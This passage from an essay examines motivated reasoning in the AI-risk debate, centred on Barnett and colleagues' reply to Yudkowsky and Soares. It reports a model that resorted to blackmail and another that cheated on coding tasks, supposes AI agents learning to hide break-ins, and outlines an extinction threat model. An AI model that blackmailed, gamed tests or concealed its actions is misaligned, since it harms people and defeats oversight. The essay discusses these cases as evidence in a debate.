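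The same arithmetic applies to them. If the original judge had no motive and disbelieved the claim, the woman's estimate should fall from 5% to about 1%. But suppose he sold AI systems, and this would lead half of the judges who would otherwise have believed the claim to disbelieve it. His disbelief should then lower her estimate only to about 3%. His business means she should give his opinion less weight, but it gives her no reason to think the danger is real.

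Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) is a good test of whether readers can judge a belief separately from the motive for holding it. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, and they begin by saying that critics tell them their work will destroy the world. If the critics are right, the founders should presumably stop, so they have an obvious motive to think the critics are wrong. But they also give arguments that readers can check.

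Barnett and colleagues are responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs trained by anything like current methods will develop preferences very different from human ones, and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues complain that the book relies on parables and makes no testable predictions about existing systems. Yudkowsky and Soares do list cases of misbehaviour, including a model that resorted to blackmail and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that such misbehaviour is rare and very human, so it does not support a theory of alien preferences.

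Yudkowsky and Soares think that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of what an AI wants, because companies train their models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. But the cookies hardly help to tell a generous coworker from a poisoner, since both would bring them. We trust the coworker because long experience has taught us that very few coworkers are poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience of machines more intelligent than people, and the dispute is about how likely such machines are to be dangerous.

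Barnett and colleagues are right, though, that if bad behaviour supports a theory, good behaviour must count against it to some degree. If blackmail is more probable when the theory is true, the absence of blackmail must be less probable when the theory is true. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that each friendly conversation is only very slight evidence against their theory, but they can't treat blackmail as evidence for it and friendly conversations as no evidence at all.

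The two sides also disagree about whether engineers can learn from their mistakes. Barnett and colleagues expect a long stage in which AI, like Microsoft, would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. During that stage, engineers would have time to find and fix problems, as they did with cars and planes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that engineers will learn only from systems too weak to kill everyone, and that what they learn will have to work the first time on a system that can. Barnett and colleagues wrote before the incidents of 2026, which showed that engineers do not always catch a problem before it affects people outside the company.

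Readers who commented on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues mostly discussed its arguments. One said that logical arguments count as well as experiments, since some dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable systems. This reader also complained that when researchers do produce such behaviour in a simple test, people dismiss the test as artificial. Another thought the dispute about alien preferences was beside the point, because a superintelligent human might also be dangerous, simply by being selfish. On LessWrong, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reproduces the text and comments on possible errors where they occur, an approach Lewis would probably have approved of.

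Barnett and colleagues also say the book's method is closer to theology than to science, because it reasons at length about ultrapowerful beings and presents a stark choice between success and extinction. They warn that it would be unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares as religious leaders, and by "theology" they mean a way of arguing that nobody can test. They could have said "untestable" instead, since the comparison with theology encourages readers to dismiss the two men in that way.

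### Whether psychology crowds out the arguments

Some people who work on AI risk think critics already talk too much about psychology. A commenter on Valentine's essay about chilling out in 2028 accepted that emotional motives might draw some individuals to AI safety, but doubted that they explained why the field exists or gave any reason to question its forecasts. The commenter wanted everyone to return to the evidence and the theory, but Valentine replied that he heard almost nothing else. Most of the psychological remarks he had seen on Twitter struck him as potshots.

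They may both be right about what they hear, since a researcher whom strangers accuse of belonging to a cult hears a lot of psychology, while someone who mostly talks to other rationalists hears a lot about AI. Discussing motives does the most harm when it replaces an argument people could have checked. It is more useful when people have to decide whom to trust, or how far to trust their own feelings.

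Another commenter suggested two remedies that do not require people to work out their motives. One is to do as much empirical research as possible, because it involves a lot of mundane work. The other is to have friends outside the community that studies the danger of AI, so that people who change their minds about it do not lose all their friends.

### Telling motivated belief from belief based on evidence

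People who follow the evidence have to expect that some of it might count against their belief. Suppose a believer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30%. She thinks there is a 40% chance that AI agents will break into more computer systems next year, and says this would raise her estimate to 45%. To be consistent, she has to lower it to 20% if they do not, because 40% of 45 plus 60% of 20 is 30. If she says a quiet year would also raise her estimate, because it would mean the agents had learned to hide, she resembles the doting mother.

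Researchers could ask believers and sceptics such questions before the year began, then see whether they changed their estimates as they had said they would. A sceptic would fail the test too if they planned to treat break-ins as proof that companies were finding problems in time, and a year without break-ins as proof that there were no problems to find. Failing would not show which motive was responsible, and some people would fail only because they are bad at probability. But if these mistakes mainly favoured what people already believed, carelessness would not explain them well.

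Another experiment could vary how much the belief lets people feel they matter, without changing the evidence for it. Everyone would read the same report on the dangers of AI. Half would then read that people with their skills could do a great deal to prevent a catastrophe, and the other half that only a few heads of government could. Both groups would estimate how likely a catastrophe was if nobody did anything more to prevent it. That likelihood doesn't depend on whether they could help, so people who followed the evidence should give about the same estimates in both groups. If those told they could help gave higher estimates, and the difference was largest among people with a strong need to matter, the motive would probably be affecting their beliefs.

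The same experiment could test sceptics by telling half of the participants that they would lose their jobs under strict rules on AI. Those job losses might make the rules a bad idea, but they wouldn't make the danger any smaller.

Researchers could also ask people to judge the quality of a study before telling them its results. They could then tell half the people that the results made a catastrophe seem more likely, tell the other half that the results made it seem less likely, and ask everyone to judge the study again. If believers found new faults only when the results were reassuring, or sceptics only when the results were alarming, they would be judging the method by its result.

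Bets can test whether people mean what they say. In the discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant offered to bet up to $10,000 against the early arrival of advanced AI or its supposed consequences. Someone who expects such AI soon and has the money should find the offer attractive, although a bet on extinction would have to pay the believer in advance, since nobody could collect afterwards. Accepting would show that she was sincere, but her judgement could still be poor. To find out whether a need to matter distorts judgement, researchers would have to check, across many such bets, whether people with a stronger need lost more often.
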